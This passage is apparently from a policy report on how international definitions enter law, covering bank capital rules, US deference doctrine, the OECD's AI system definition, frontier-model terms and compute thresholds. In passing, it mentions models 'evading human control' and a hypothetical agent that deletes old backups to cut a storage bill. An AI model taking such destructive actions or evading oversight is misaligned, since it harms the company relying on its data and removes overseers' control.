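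The effect was visible at Thai Danu Bank, which belonged to a Singaporean group, DBS, that had to report under both countries' rules. Under Singapore's rules, the bank's bad loans were about five times larger, and it was technically insolvent, though it was solvent under Thailand's. This is the best single piece of evidence in the paper because only the definitions differed. It is still only one bank, and Walter does not assume it was representative.

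The loose definitions were not the only cause, however. Singapore and Hong Kong started from the same accord and set minimum ratios of 12%, well above what Basel required. Walter argues that the crisis had hurt their banks less, so they could afford to comply. Thai and Indonesian regulators could not have applied strict rules without closing banks or spending public money that their governments did not have. Walter concedes that leniency may have been the only workable policy. The loose text made it easy for governments to pretend, since a regulator could report 13% without breaking any rule, but it did not give them the motive.

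Walter argues that the IMF and the World Bank, whose job was to assess compliance, had reasons to stay quiet about failures to comply, because declaring a country's banks undercapitalised could start a bank run. By February 2004, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had published none of the assessments.

Cosmetic compliance persisted after the Asian financial crisis. Walter (2008), in *Governing finance*, found varying degrees of it in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, and emphasised that family ownership of firms made real compliance costly. Carney (2011), in *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia*, wrote more than a decade after the crisis that actors in the region "generally feign compliance" with international rules on corporate governance. More precise definitions would have made the pretence easier to detect, but they might also have led governments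 not to adopt the standards, as happened with the more detailed accounting standards.

### How to correct a term already in law

Legislators can order a review when they pass the law. This takes almost no effort, and some AI laws include such clauses. But a review only obliges someone to write a report. The report that the EU ordered on its ownership threshold, for instance, led to no change. A review is more useful if someone has been collecting evidence on what the definition misses, and the firms that the definition covers are unlikely to do that.

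A dynamic reference lets a correction take effect without the legislature acting, but the international body must first make that correction in its own text, which can take years. The law may also forbid dynamic references. When a US federal agency incorporates an outside publication into its regulations, federal rules limit the reference to the approved edition and exclude later amendments, so American air cargo rules can fall behind ICAO's.

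Delegated powers let a regulator or minister change a definition without a new statute. The UK has done this for several bank capital terms by moving them into its regulator's rulebook. In the EU, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows legislators to let the Commission supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law. Legislators must specify the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and can keep the right to revoke it or to veto what the Commission does. For example, legislators set the EU's 25% ownership threshold themselves and left only the exceptions for riskier companies to the Commission.

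Specialist agencies have even less discretion. Since the *Meroni* rulings of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has not allowed institutions to delegate broad discretion to outside bodies. In 2014, however, it let the markets regulator ESMA use emergency powers over short selling, because legislators had defined those powers closely and courts could review their use. An EU agency can therefore draft the technical detail of a definition, but the Commission normally has to adopt it before it becomes binding.

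Interpretive guidance is the quickest remedy but the weakest, because governments can object that it goes beyond the agreed text, as the EU did over bank-owned insurers. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring the guidance in the law itself. In 2014, Basel's reviewers criticised the EU for letting banks that use their own risk models permanently exempt some loans from those models, such as loans to governments. The EU answered that its law already required the European Banking Authority to issue guidelines limiting the practice by 2018. The reviewers still thought the law had to change.

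The legal force of guidance in the EU is less clear than it used to be. An article on Völkerrechtsblog cites the Court of Justice's ruling in *Fédération bancaire française* for the idea that soft law can acquire legal force through consistent practice. That is a broad reading of the 2021 ruling, because the Court held that the banking guidelines were not binding, though national courts could ask it to rule on their validity.

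### What American agencies can still define

In June 2024, American agencies lost some of their power to settle what vague statutes mean. For forty years, courts had followed the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, which concerned the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency had interpreted the term so that states could treat a group of polluting devices as a single source. The Court accepted this interpretation because the statute was ambiguous and the reading was permissible, even if a judge would have read it differently. Under *Chevron*, an agency could later change its interpretation, and could sometimes override an earlier court ruling.

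The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now find the best reading of a statute for themselves. They may still consult the agency's view, which the Court considers especially useful if the agency formed it around the time Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. This makes correction harder, because an agency that changes its reading will carry less weight in court, even if the first reading was wrong or technology has overtaken it.

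The ruling still lets Congress have an agency define a term. The Supreme Court cited a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined by Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulations. It also recognised that Congress can use words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" to leave an agency some flexibility. Goodson (2025) calls such words "unambiguously open-ended". They leave a choice open, but Congress clearly meant the agency to make it. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) discuss how two paragraphs of the opinion on this point leave agencies more room than the rest might suggest.

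Congress can therefore still give agencies the job of defining technical terms if it says so expressly, and Adams and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that American lawmakers can no longer do this. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, the Congressional Research Service lawyer Barczewski (2024) expects that Congress may respond with more express delegations or more specific statutes. Congress can no longer write a vague term without saying who should define it and count on the courts to defer to the agency. For a term copied from an international text, one clause naming the regulator that is to define it may be enough to delegate the job.

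## How did the OECD's definition of an AI system get into law?

The main international definition of an AI system dates only from 2019, whereas banking and aviation regulators have had decades to find the faults in their terms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, wrote the definition and has already rewritten it once. American federal law still contains the 2019 wording, while the EU and Colorado have adopted versions of the new wording.

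The definition is part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of non-binding principles that governments agree to follow. More than 50 experts worked on the principles in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the Recommendation that May. Unlike FATF, which grades countries on their money-laundering laws and publishes a list of those that fall short, the OECD does neither for AI laws. Its definition probably spread because legislators needed one and dozens of governments had already agreed to this one.

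The drafters defined an "AI system" because "AI" alone was too abstract for policy. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, no clear line separates AI from other software. Optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into text, uses textbook AI methods, but most people no longer think of it as AI.

### What the OECD changed in 2023

The OECD's Council adopted a new definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, three weeks after a committee approved the draft. The whole Recommendation was due for review by 2024, but members revised the definition first. ChatGPT was about a year old, and the EU was close to finishing its AI Act. The old and new definitions both begin with a "machine-based system" but differ in almost every phrase after that.

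| Part of the definition | May 2019 | November 2023 | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers do not program every objective directly |
| What the system does | It can "make" outputs | It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input matters, whether it is data or rules, and whether people or machines provide it |
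| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Adds "content" | To make clear that generative AI counts |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Autonomy | Systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems go on changing in use, and the old wording could suggest that one system's autonomy rises and falls |

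The change to the objectives matters most. Under the 2019 wording, a person sets an objective and the system pursues it. This fits a program whose developer codes the goal as a score to maximise, but it fits a large language model less well. The OECD explained when it published the revision that such a model acquires its objectives partly by imitating human-written text and partly from human feedback on its answers. The engineers may not know exactly which objectives it has picked up. Objectives can also be implicit in rules. For example, a self-driving car's program may include a rule to stop at red lights but not the rule's purpose, which is to avoid accidents.

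The OECD still holds that every AI system's objectives can be traced back to a human, even if the system develops sub-objectives or sets objectives for other systems. The revision therefore means that a system can count as AI without proof that a person defined its objective, not that machines choose their own purposes.

The OECD regards content as a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. On that view, the 2019 wording covered ChatGPT even before "content" was added.

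### Who borrowed from whom

Much of the wording in the OECD's new definition was already in the EU's own drafts, although *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (IAPP, 2023), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, reported that the new wording would be the basis for the EU's. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 used "human-defined objectives", as the OECD then did, but already listed "content" among the outputs. *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act* (Boone, 2023) shows that the Council's version of November 2022 dropped "human-defined" and described a system that "infers" how to achieve its objectives. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 had both "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments".

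The OECD and the EU worked on their definitions at the same time, with many of the same governments involved, so the drafts do not show who thought of each phrase first. But the OECD said it wanted its definition to match the laws then under discussion in the EU and Japan, which helps explain why the new wording became law so quickly. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, a month after the OECD's revision, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Like the FAA with "runway incursion", the EU adopted an international definition that already suited it.

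### The 2019 wording in American law

Congress put the 2019 wording into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research. The act became law on 1 January 2021, about 19 months after the OECD published its text.

Congress made two changes, which remain in the U.S. Code (2024), the official compilation of federal statutes. It attached the definition to the words "artificial intelligence", an abstract term that the OECD had avoided. It also added that AI systems perceive their environments, abstract those perceptions into models "in an automated manner", and use the models to suggest options. The OECD's expert group had described the same three steps in 2019 but allowed for models that people build by hand. Congress left out hand-built models, so the American definition may not cover programs whose rules people wrote.

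The United States already had another definition, from a 2018 defence act. Adams and colleagues group almost all legal definitions of AI into four families, which originally had different purposes.

| Family | Where it began | What it covers | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | US defence act, 2018 | Anything that fits one of five descriptions, such as a system that acts "like a human" | Organising and funding military AI |
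| AI system | OECD, 2019 | Machine-based systems that produce certain outputs | A common basis for policy across countries |
| Automated decision system | Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in Congress | Systems that affect important decisions about people, whatever the technology | Regulating the effects of those decisions |
| General-purpose AI | EU AI Act | Models with many possible uses | Regulating the companies that make them |

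The defence definition is the handbook's best example of drafters reusing text with little regard for its original purpose. A broad definition suited the Defense Department, which wanted to count and fund as many AI projects as possible. One of its five descriptions covers any technique "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which could arguably include basic statistics. Congress reused the definition in a 2022 act on AI in government, as did the White House budget office in an April 2025 memorandum on how agencies should use AI. Nathan Walker, who wrote the handbook's entry on the 2020 act, calls these references incorrect. That may be too strong, since Congress did not have to use the 2020 act's newer definition, but civilian agencies now have to work with two definitions.

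Presidents of both parties have mostly used the 2020 definition. Walker counts six executive orders by Joe Biden and Donald Trump between 2023 and 2025 that include it. Biden's main order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), came nine days before the OECD abandoned the wording. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but the replacement he signed three days later (Federal Register, 2025) refers to the same section of the statute. A Senate bill in the current Congress (govinfo) also refers to it.

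Such references are easy to write, but they make the definition harder to correct. The Supreme Court explained in 2019 that a statute referring to a specific section of another statute normally adopts that section as it read when the referring statute was enacted. The statutes that borrowed the 2020 definition might therefore keep the old wording even if Congress amended the original.

The outdated definition seems to have done little harm so far, because the 2020 act mainly sets up offices, committees and research programmes. It would matter more if Congress used the definition to impose duties on companies, as the EU did with its broad definition of a benchmark.

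### The 2023 wording in three legal texts

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act takes the terms "explicit or implicit objectives", "infers", "content" and "physical or virtual environments" from the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system. Adams and colleagues list the Act among the texts that use the 2019 definition, which is true of the Commission's 2021 proposal but not of the final law.

The Act kept one phrase from the OECD's 2019 definition, "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had dropped as misleading. The OECD was only observing that AI systems differ in how autonomous they are, whereas the Act makes autonomy part of the test for what counts as an AI system. According to the preamble, a system must have some independence from human involvement, so software that needs a person to carry out every step falls outside the definition. Adaptiveness is optional,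 because the Act covers systems that "may" exhibit it.

Colorado enacted its definition on 17 May 2024, six months after the OECD's revision, in a law against discrimination by AI systems. The definition followed the OECD's 2023 wording but left out autonomy and adaptiveness, and it covers "any" machine-based system with "any" explicit or implicit objective. The legislature limited the effect of this breadth by applying the main duties only to high-risk systems, meaning those used for important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and healthcare. Calculators and spell-checkers are exempt unless they make such decisions. The EU adopted a similar solution for benchmarks after years of problems. Colorado postponed the law before it took effect, and Adams and colleagues still listed it as postponed in March 2026.

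The closest copy of the OECD's definition is in the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members and is separate from the EU. Article 2 of the treaty repeats the definition almost word for word, including the sentence on autonomy, and the treaty's explanatory report credits the OECD. The United States signed on the first day, although the treaty uses the 2023 wording and its own statute still has the 2019 wording.

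### Is a points system AI?

Suppose a city's housing office uses a program to rank applicants. Officials set it to give 30 points for an overcrowded home, 20 for a child under five and 10 for each year on the waiting list, and to recommend priority for anyone with at least 60. A family that meets the first two conditions and has waited two years scores 30 + 20 + 2 × 10 = 70, so the program recommends priority.

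Under the OECD's 2019 wording, this program is an AI system because it is a machine that makes recommendations for an objective that people defined. Under the 2023 wording, the answer depends on whether the program "infers" anything or only adds numbers. The OECD's explanation suggests that it does infer, because input includes rules that people write and the definition covers both simple and complex systems.

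In the EU, the program would not be an AI system. The Act's preamble excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined only by people. The Council had put this exclusion into its 2022 draft to separate AI from "more classical software systems", as Boone notes. Whether the program is an AI system determines whether the office has any duties under the Act, because the Act treats AI systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. In Colorado, the program would probably be a high-risk AI system, since the handbook's entry on the state's law counts rule-based systems as AI and housing is on the list of important decisions.

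The EU can defend the exclusion by arguing that anyone can read the 30, 20 and 10 and object to them, which is much harder with a system that learned its rules from data. But an unfair rule harms applicants just as much if a person wrote it. An office could also avoid the Act by keeping to rules written by people, though many offices would be better off doing so.

The definition's wording on objectives also matters for AI agents. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its data storage bill by a fifth, and the agent decides to delete old backups. The 2023 wording clearly covers the agent. Under the 2019 wording, the company might argue that no human defined the objective of deleting backups. That argument is weak, because the definition applies to the system as a whole and a person did define the objective of cutting the bill. It is a little stronger if the agent takes its instructions from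 another agent, because its immediate objective then comes from a machine.

| Program | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points system with handwritten rules | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Chess program that searches ahead using handwritten formulas | Covered | Covered | Not covered, according to the Commission |
| Credit score from a simple statistical model fitted to past loans | Covered | Covered | Doubtful |
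| Agent that sets its own sub-goals | Covered, with some room for argument | Covered | Covered |

### The Commission's guidelines

The table's answers for the chess program and the credit score come from guidelines that the AI Act required the Commission to write. The Commission published them on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition and the Act's first bans began to apply. They divide Article 3(1) into seven elements and explain each one. A system can meet the definition even if some elements are present only during development or only during use. The guidelines give no automatic test or complete list of AI systems, so each system needs its own assessment.

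It did describe four kinds of software that fall outside the definition: some systems for mathematical optimisation, basic data processing such as sorting a spreadsheet, programs that rely on classical rules of thumb, and simple predictions such as using last year's average as this year's forecast. Its example of a program that relies on rules of thumb is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions without learning from data.

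The OECD, however, uses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to explain how AI systems work when people supply the knowledge. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the rules of chess, and it found good moves mainly by reasoning about how the game might go. The OECD and the Commission therefore apply nearly identical words to similar machines and reach opposite answers. The word "aerodrome" caused the same kind of distortion in the FAA's runway figures.

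In the most contentious passage, on optimisation, the Commission appears to exclude linear and logistic regression, which are standard statistical methods for estimating how one thing depends on others. Lenders have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The Commission accepts that such models can infer but says they do not go beyond basic data processing. Article 3(1) makes inference the test, so the exclusion has a weak legal basis. The EU objected on similar grounds when the Basel Committee used an FAQ to add a condition on bank-owned insurers.

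The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The Commission also has no power to change the definition. Under its 2021 proposal, it could have updated a list of AI techniques, including statistical and search methods, that was attached to the Act. Boone acknowledged that this power would help the law keep up with technology but objected that it would reduce legal certainty and avoid a full legislative debate. The legislators removed the list, which made Article 3(1) more stable but left the guidelines as the only quick way to deal with the definition's faults.

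### What critics say about the 2023 wording

Margaret Mitchell, the computer scientist who wrote the handbook's entry on the revision, thinks the OECD made its definition worse. She finds "implicit objectives" unclear even to specialists. "Infers" has one meaning in machine learning and another in ordinary speech, where it suggests a mind that reasons. She argues that the word excludes rule-based programs that researchers have always called AI, including Deep Blue, but that the definition covers conventional weather forecasting, which calculates from sensor readings and the equations of physics and which few people consider AI.

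She also objects that the revision removed people from the definition. "Human-defined" at least reminded readers that someone builds these systems, and the new text doesn't mention that people often created their training data.

Other contributors to the handbook see the 2019 phrase "human-defined objectives" as the problem. Christine Custis points to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method in which AI models judge other models' answers against principles that people wrote, so human influence is indirect. Walker wants Congress to write "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", which would cover agents while still referring to humans.

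Walker's wording is probably better than either of the OECD's versions, but the loss of "human-defined" matters less than Mitchell suggests. The definition determines which systems a law covers, while other provisions assign responsibility for them. The EU and Colorado both place duties on the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. The OECD says that its definition deliberately leaves out liability, and that legislators may need to add criteria to narrow it. The breadth that Mitchell criticises is therefore partly intentional, as it was in IOSCO's definition of a benchmark. Her criticism applies more to legislators who copy the definition without adding those criteria.

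The industry's view of the 2023 definition is unclear. Mitchell does not know of any practitioners who use it. Walker reports widespread industry support for the OECD's approach and cites the Business Software Alliance, a lobby group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. But the group recommended the OECD's definition in February 2023, nine months before the OECD revised it. It may also have cared more about having the same definition in every country than about this particular one.

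### From "artificial" to "Super"

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts. It defines Super Intelligence as the technologies that the 2020 act calls artificial intelligence. The OECD's 2019 wording has therefore been used to define "AI system", "artificial intelligence" and now "Super Intelligence".

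Outside the government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. The order's definition of "Super Intelligence" includes a program that recommends films. The two meanings are likely to cause confusion, because some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence in the older sense.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that officials had mostly complied but that both terms still appeared on government websites. A State Department page calls one initiative the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times. California's governor responded to the order by telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". A company could now find one term in a federal document and the other in its contracts and state law, even where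 both refer to the same software. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an article for privacy professionals, advises companies to work out how to handle both terms before they start replacing every "AI".

The order could eventually change the legal definition as well. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to the existing definition of AI. The proposal could replace "human-defined objectives", but it could also move the definition further from the OECD's. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), expects it to reflect a September speech in which Kratsios argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. Congress would have to pass any new definition. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from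 California, has said that from next year Congress will use "SI" only for models at or near superintelligence in the older sense.

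## Which AI models do the new laws cover, and who chose the thresholds?

The OECD's definition of an AI system covers both film recommendation programs and the most powerful chatbots. Legislators who worried mainly about the most powerful models needed a narrower term, and they have used four: "foundation model", "dual-use foundation model", "general-purpose AI model" and "frontier model". These terms came from researchers, companies and individual governments, not from an international standard-setting body. The laws also rely on compute thresholds, under which legal duties apply when training a model takes more than a set number of computing operations.

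### Where the terms came from

Researchers at Stanford University coined "foundation model" in 2021. Unlike earlier systems, which were usually built for one purpose each, a foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. SB 53, a 2025 Californian law on the most advanced models, keeps both features in its definition and adds that the model must be designed for "generality of output". Adams and colleagues expect disputes over the law's phrases "broad data set" and "wide range of distinctive tasks", because the legislature defined neither.

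President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, used the narrower term "dual-use foundation model". Security specialists had long used "dual-use" for technologies, such as nuclear power, that can be used for good or harm. To meet the order's definition, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and be good at dangerous tasks or easy to modify so that it would be. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

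The EU's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. The Council and the Parliament added one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

It is unclear who coined "frontier model". In July 2023, researchers including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft published the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum used the term for models more capable than the most advanced ones then in existence, a standard that rises as models improve. California replaced that standard with a fixed amount of compute, so the term has a different meaning in law than it had for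 the companies.

The OECD did play an indirect part, as SB 53's definitions show. The definitions come from four different sources, and each narrows the one before it.

| Term in SB 53 | Test | Where the test came from |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence model | Infers from its input how to generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives | The OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system |
| Foundation model | Broad training data, general output, adaptable to many tasks | Stanford, 2021 |
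| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Biden's order, 2023 |
| Large frontier developer | Annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | California's legislature, 2025 |

The OECD's wording covers almost any AI model, so the thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue determine which companies have duties.

### What each law requires

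The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models in the Act's top class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, when, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), its AI Office began enforcing them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line.

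California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes its duties as much like California's, except that developers have only 72 hours to report an incident and large ones must file a disclosure statement every two years. The Illinois law takes effect the same day and imposes similar duties. From January 2028, it will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level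 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first.

New York's legislators originally wrote a different definition, which covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature then adopted California's version, and Illinois modelled much of its own law on the other two. Three states enacted the same threshold between September 2025 and July 2026, with no international body grading them or threatening to list them. Copying another state's definition saved drafting time and spared developers three sets of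 rules, but none of the three states had yet seen how the definition worked in practice.

The laws differ in how they treat models that a company never sells. California's law covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and it requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using such models internally. Duties under the EU AI Act depend on placing a model on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models still in research or development. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models kept in-house may still fall under the Act.

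### How to count training compute

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate a model's training compute, *C*.

The first uses the model's design. For many large language models:

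*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. The formula multiplies by 6 because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

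The second uses the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the training time in seconds, *H* each chip's maximum speed and *U* the average share of that speed the chips reach. If the same developer runs 20,000 chips for 26 days, or about 2.25 million seconds, and each chip reaches 40% of its maximum 10^15 operations a second, the formula gives 20,000 × (2.25 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP again. The EU would presume that this model carries systemic risk, but it would need more than five times as much compute to count as a frontier model in California.

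Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer uses a model to generate 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It need not count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train the new one (distillation). The last exclusion could matter a great deal, because a small model can gain much of its parent's ability while its developer reports little compute.

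California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Adams and colleagues present this as a change from earlier thresholds, which typically covered only the initial training, but the EU's preamble also counts fine-tuning. California's definition, unlike the EU's preamble, doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could reach different totals under the two laws. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer in California, because the company itself must have used enough compute to meet the threshold.

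The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

### Why 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26?

The Commission gave the fullest explanation for the lowest threshold. It treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Act's preamble treats having a billion parameters as a sign of generality, so the Commission estimated the compute used to train eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and only one was clearly below 10^23.

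Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission's consultation draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10^23 after deciding that some of its original examples were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. The choice of examples therefore determined the threshold, but this matters less because the figure is only indicative. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if training it took 10^24 FLOP.

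The EU's second figure, 10^25, is in the Act itself. The preamble explains why compute is a relevant measure but not why the threshold is 10^25. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, the Commission said it would cover the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Adams and colleagues also see the threshold as a way to cover specific major companies. They compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets special rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Legislators seem to have first decided which companies to regulate and then chosen a threshold that covered them.

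Biden's October 2023 order introduced the 10^26 threshold without explanation. It directed the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for when developers had to report to the government, and 10^26 applied only until it did. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which could help someone design a pathogen. No model released by then is known to have passed 10^26, so the order was aimed at the next generation.

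California's legislators copied the number, along with the order's unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations", into SB 1047, a 2024 bill. The bill paired the threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but SB 53 used the same number. A supporter quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 argued that it would reach only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. That argument supports a high threshold, but not this specific one. A temporary figure from a revoked order is now in the statutes of three states, much as FATF's example of a 25% ownership stake became a norm.

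The $500 million revenue test was an even more political choice. Legislators raised it from $100 million in September 2025 in response to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The Trump administration's order on "frontier models" set up a voluntary scheme and left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

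### Does compute measure capability?

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Legislators adopted it because early research had found that models trained with more compute tended to be more capable, and because nobody could reliably predict when a dangerous ability would appear.

Newsom raised the best-known objection in his 2024 veto message, writing that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. The committee that analysed SB 53 a year later unintentionally supplied an example when it listed R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, among modern frontier models. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1's base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion parameters for each one. The first formula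 gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The further training that produced R1 was small by comparison, so R1 is not a frontier model under SB 53.

Because the thresholds are fixed, they will cover fewer models of a given ability as the compute needed to train them falls. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If training compute fell as fast, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP one year would take 7.7 × 10^24 the next, which is below even the EU's threshold. Training compute probably falls more slowly, because Epoch's estimate concerns the cost of running models to answer questions, and some of the saving comes from cheaper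 chips.

A fixed threshold also covers models that are no longer among the most capable. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be well behind the best models of their time. The law can therefore cover an older, inefficient model while missing an efficient one that matches the leaders.

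Compute thresholds have an advantage over test scores, which are available only once the model exists. Developers plan their compute before training starts, so they know in advance whether the law will apply. The EU therefore requires providers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25, which may be before training ends. The Commission also wanted a test that small developers could check easily, as banks can with a fixed ownership threshold.

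Their other argument is that the threshold determines only who must look for dangers, not which models are dangerous. New abilities tend to appear first in expensive models, whose developers will have to assess those abilities. This is persuasive for the first model with a given ability but weaker for the cheaper ones that follow, whose developers may have no duty to assess anything. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature concedes that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

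### Arguing with the number

The EU and the American states give their thresholds different legal effects. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission expects the most advanced models to become more capable over time, so a provider can submit evidence, such as benchmark scores, that its model is no longer among them. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. A provider cannot rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

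The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a panel of scientists alerts it. The factors it can consider include the size of the training data, test results and how many businesses use the model. A model like R1 could therefore come under the EU's strictest rules.

In California, New York and Illinois, the threshold of 10^26 operations is part of the legal definition of a covered model. A developer cannot exempt a model above the threshold by arguing that it is harmless, and officials cannot add a model below it. Developers get more certainty, and the state needs fewer experts. But if the threshold covers or leaves out the wrong models, the error lasts until someone changes the threshold, so it matters more who has that power.

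### Who can change the thresholds

| Threshold | Who can change it | Who gives advice |
|---|---|---|
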